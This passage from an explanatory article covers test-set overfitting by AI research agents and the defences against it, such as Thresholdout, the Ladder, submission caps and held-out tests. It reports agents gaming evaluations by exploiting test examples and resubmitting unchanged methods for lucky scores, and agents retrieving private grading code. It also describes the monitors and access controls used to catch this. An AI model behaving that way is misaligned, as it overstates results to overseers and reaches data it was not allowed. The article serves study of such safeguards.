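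The hidden constants are also very large. Suppose a developer wants to measure 800 models to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all the answers are right. These are the numbers of labelled examples that standard bounds and the theorem require:

| Approach | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| One test set, with all 800 models fixed before anyone sees a score | about 2,100 |
| A new test set for every model | about 1.7 million |
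| Thresholdout with a budget of 10 | about 68 million |

With these constants, Thresholdout needs fewer examples than new test sets only for more than about 30,000 models. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their own experiment used less noise and a holdout of only 10,000 examples. It worked, but the guarantee did not apply.

Anthropic's agents had no correct labels, so they could not have calculated a training accuracy, but the theorem also allows any other estimate in its place. For example, an agent could predict its own score, and the server could either confirm the prediction or correct it and deduct the correction from the budget.

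### Giving fewer answers

Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler method for competitions, called the Ladder. The server announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is one percentage point, a participant can see at most about 100 different scores, however many submissions they make. The error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with *k* than the majority vote's √(*k*/*n*).

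Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings for 1,785 submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's usual method. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder preserves a ranking that is already reliable, but it doesn't show that the contest needed the Ladder.

The Ladder's protection weakens when one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents that share their findings are in effect one participant with nine accounts, so a developer needs nine times as many examples unless it keeps one best score for the whole team.

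An even shorter answer may be enough for useful research. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told agents running Claude Opus only whether each new model beat the best so far. On eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With at most 50 submissions, only about 14 million sequences of yes-or-no answers can lead to a seventh improvement. That is few enough for 5,000 test examples to measure the seventh improved model's score to within 4.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence that the scores of this model and all the earlier improvements are within their margins.

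Bertran and colleagues found no overfitting even when agents saw full scores for up to several hundred rounds. They also cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting. Their agents never saw the test examples, so they could not change individual answers and compare the scores, which may explain the apparent conflict with Anthropic's experience. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 models did more than 10% better on those examples than on separate hidden data. Deliberate exploitation seems able to make a test set unreliable faster than an ordinary search for better methods does.

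A fresh agent can also help detect exploitation of the test set. It gets the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), then tries to reproduce the result. A good method usually fits in such a description, but detailed knowledge of the test examples doesn't. This check flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64.

### Submission caps

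A cap on submissions is easier to run than any of these algorithms. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) capped submissions from agents that designed watermarks, hidden statistical signals that identify AI-written text. The first agent had four submissions and each later agent had one. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the cap led to more creative ideas and less fiddling with settings. But every new agent could see the earlier results, and the agents submitted 52 designs in all. The cap limited each agent's submissions but not the total use of the test data, so it was important to check two selected designs on a separate test set, as they did.

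Submission caps also do little to protect a very small test. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a contest for coding agents that allows one submission a day and shows scores on 58 hidden tasks. An agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. A team that submitted the same agent every day for a month could expect its best score to be about three tasks, or 5 percentage points, above its average, even though the agent hadn't changed.

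Returning no scores at all avoids this. *RSI-Forge* (2026), a collection of research tasks for AI agents, lets the agents run development tests but returns no scores from the held-out test until they have finished. A developer who then picks the best of many finished agents is again selecting on the held-out test, and needs another held-out test to measure the chosen agent.

### Keeping one test out of the selection

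Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was designed to address this last problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, and never saw the test questions.

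The evaluation had three layers:

| Test | What the agents learned | What the researchers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | Their scores | Ranking the methods |
| One held-out benchmark | Nothing | Choosing among the leading methods |
| Audits with Petri | Nothing | Testing the chosen method |

In a Petri audit, one AI model invents situations that might provoke the bad behaviour, and an AI judge scores the response. No one had used these scores to choose a method, so they were the cleanest test of the three, although they depended on the AI judge. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every kind of behaviour and length of conversation. On the held-out benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model in all ten cases. When agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the results did not carry over.

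The operating system prevented the agents from reading the held-out data, which belonged to a separate user account. This precaution is sensible because OpenAI agents retrieved private grading code in July 2026, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). Before each training run in the Anthropic study, another model also checked the agent's code for forbidden data and compared the code with a written description of the method. The agent could not change this description after seeing the result.

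Agents still resubmitted unchanged methods in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions. One of these reached the top three in its ranking, but none of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. The true number may be higher, because the monitor was an AI model and may have missed some cases.

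Picking the highest-scoring method also inflates its score, even when no one games the test. The benchmarks had about 200 examples each, so the measured score of a model with a true score of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. On one such benchmark, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 9 points above its true score. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this inflation, and retesting the chosen method on a test that played no part in the selection removes it.

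Small tests can also miss harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, which they measured with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark. With so few questions, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, even though they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

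In an additional experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its goal was to maximise the early model's Petri scores, which the agents in the main study had never seen. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent used Petri to choose its training data, confirming that gain requires a different test.
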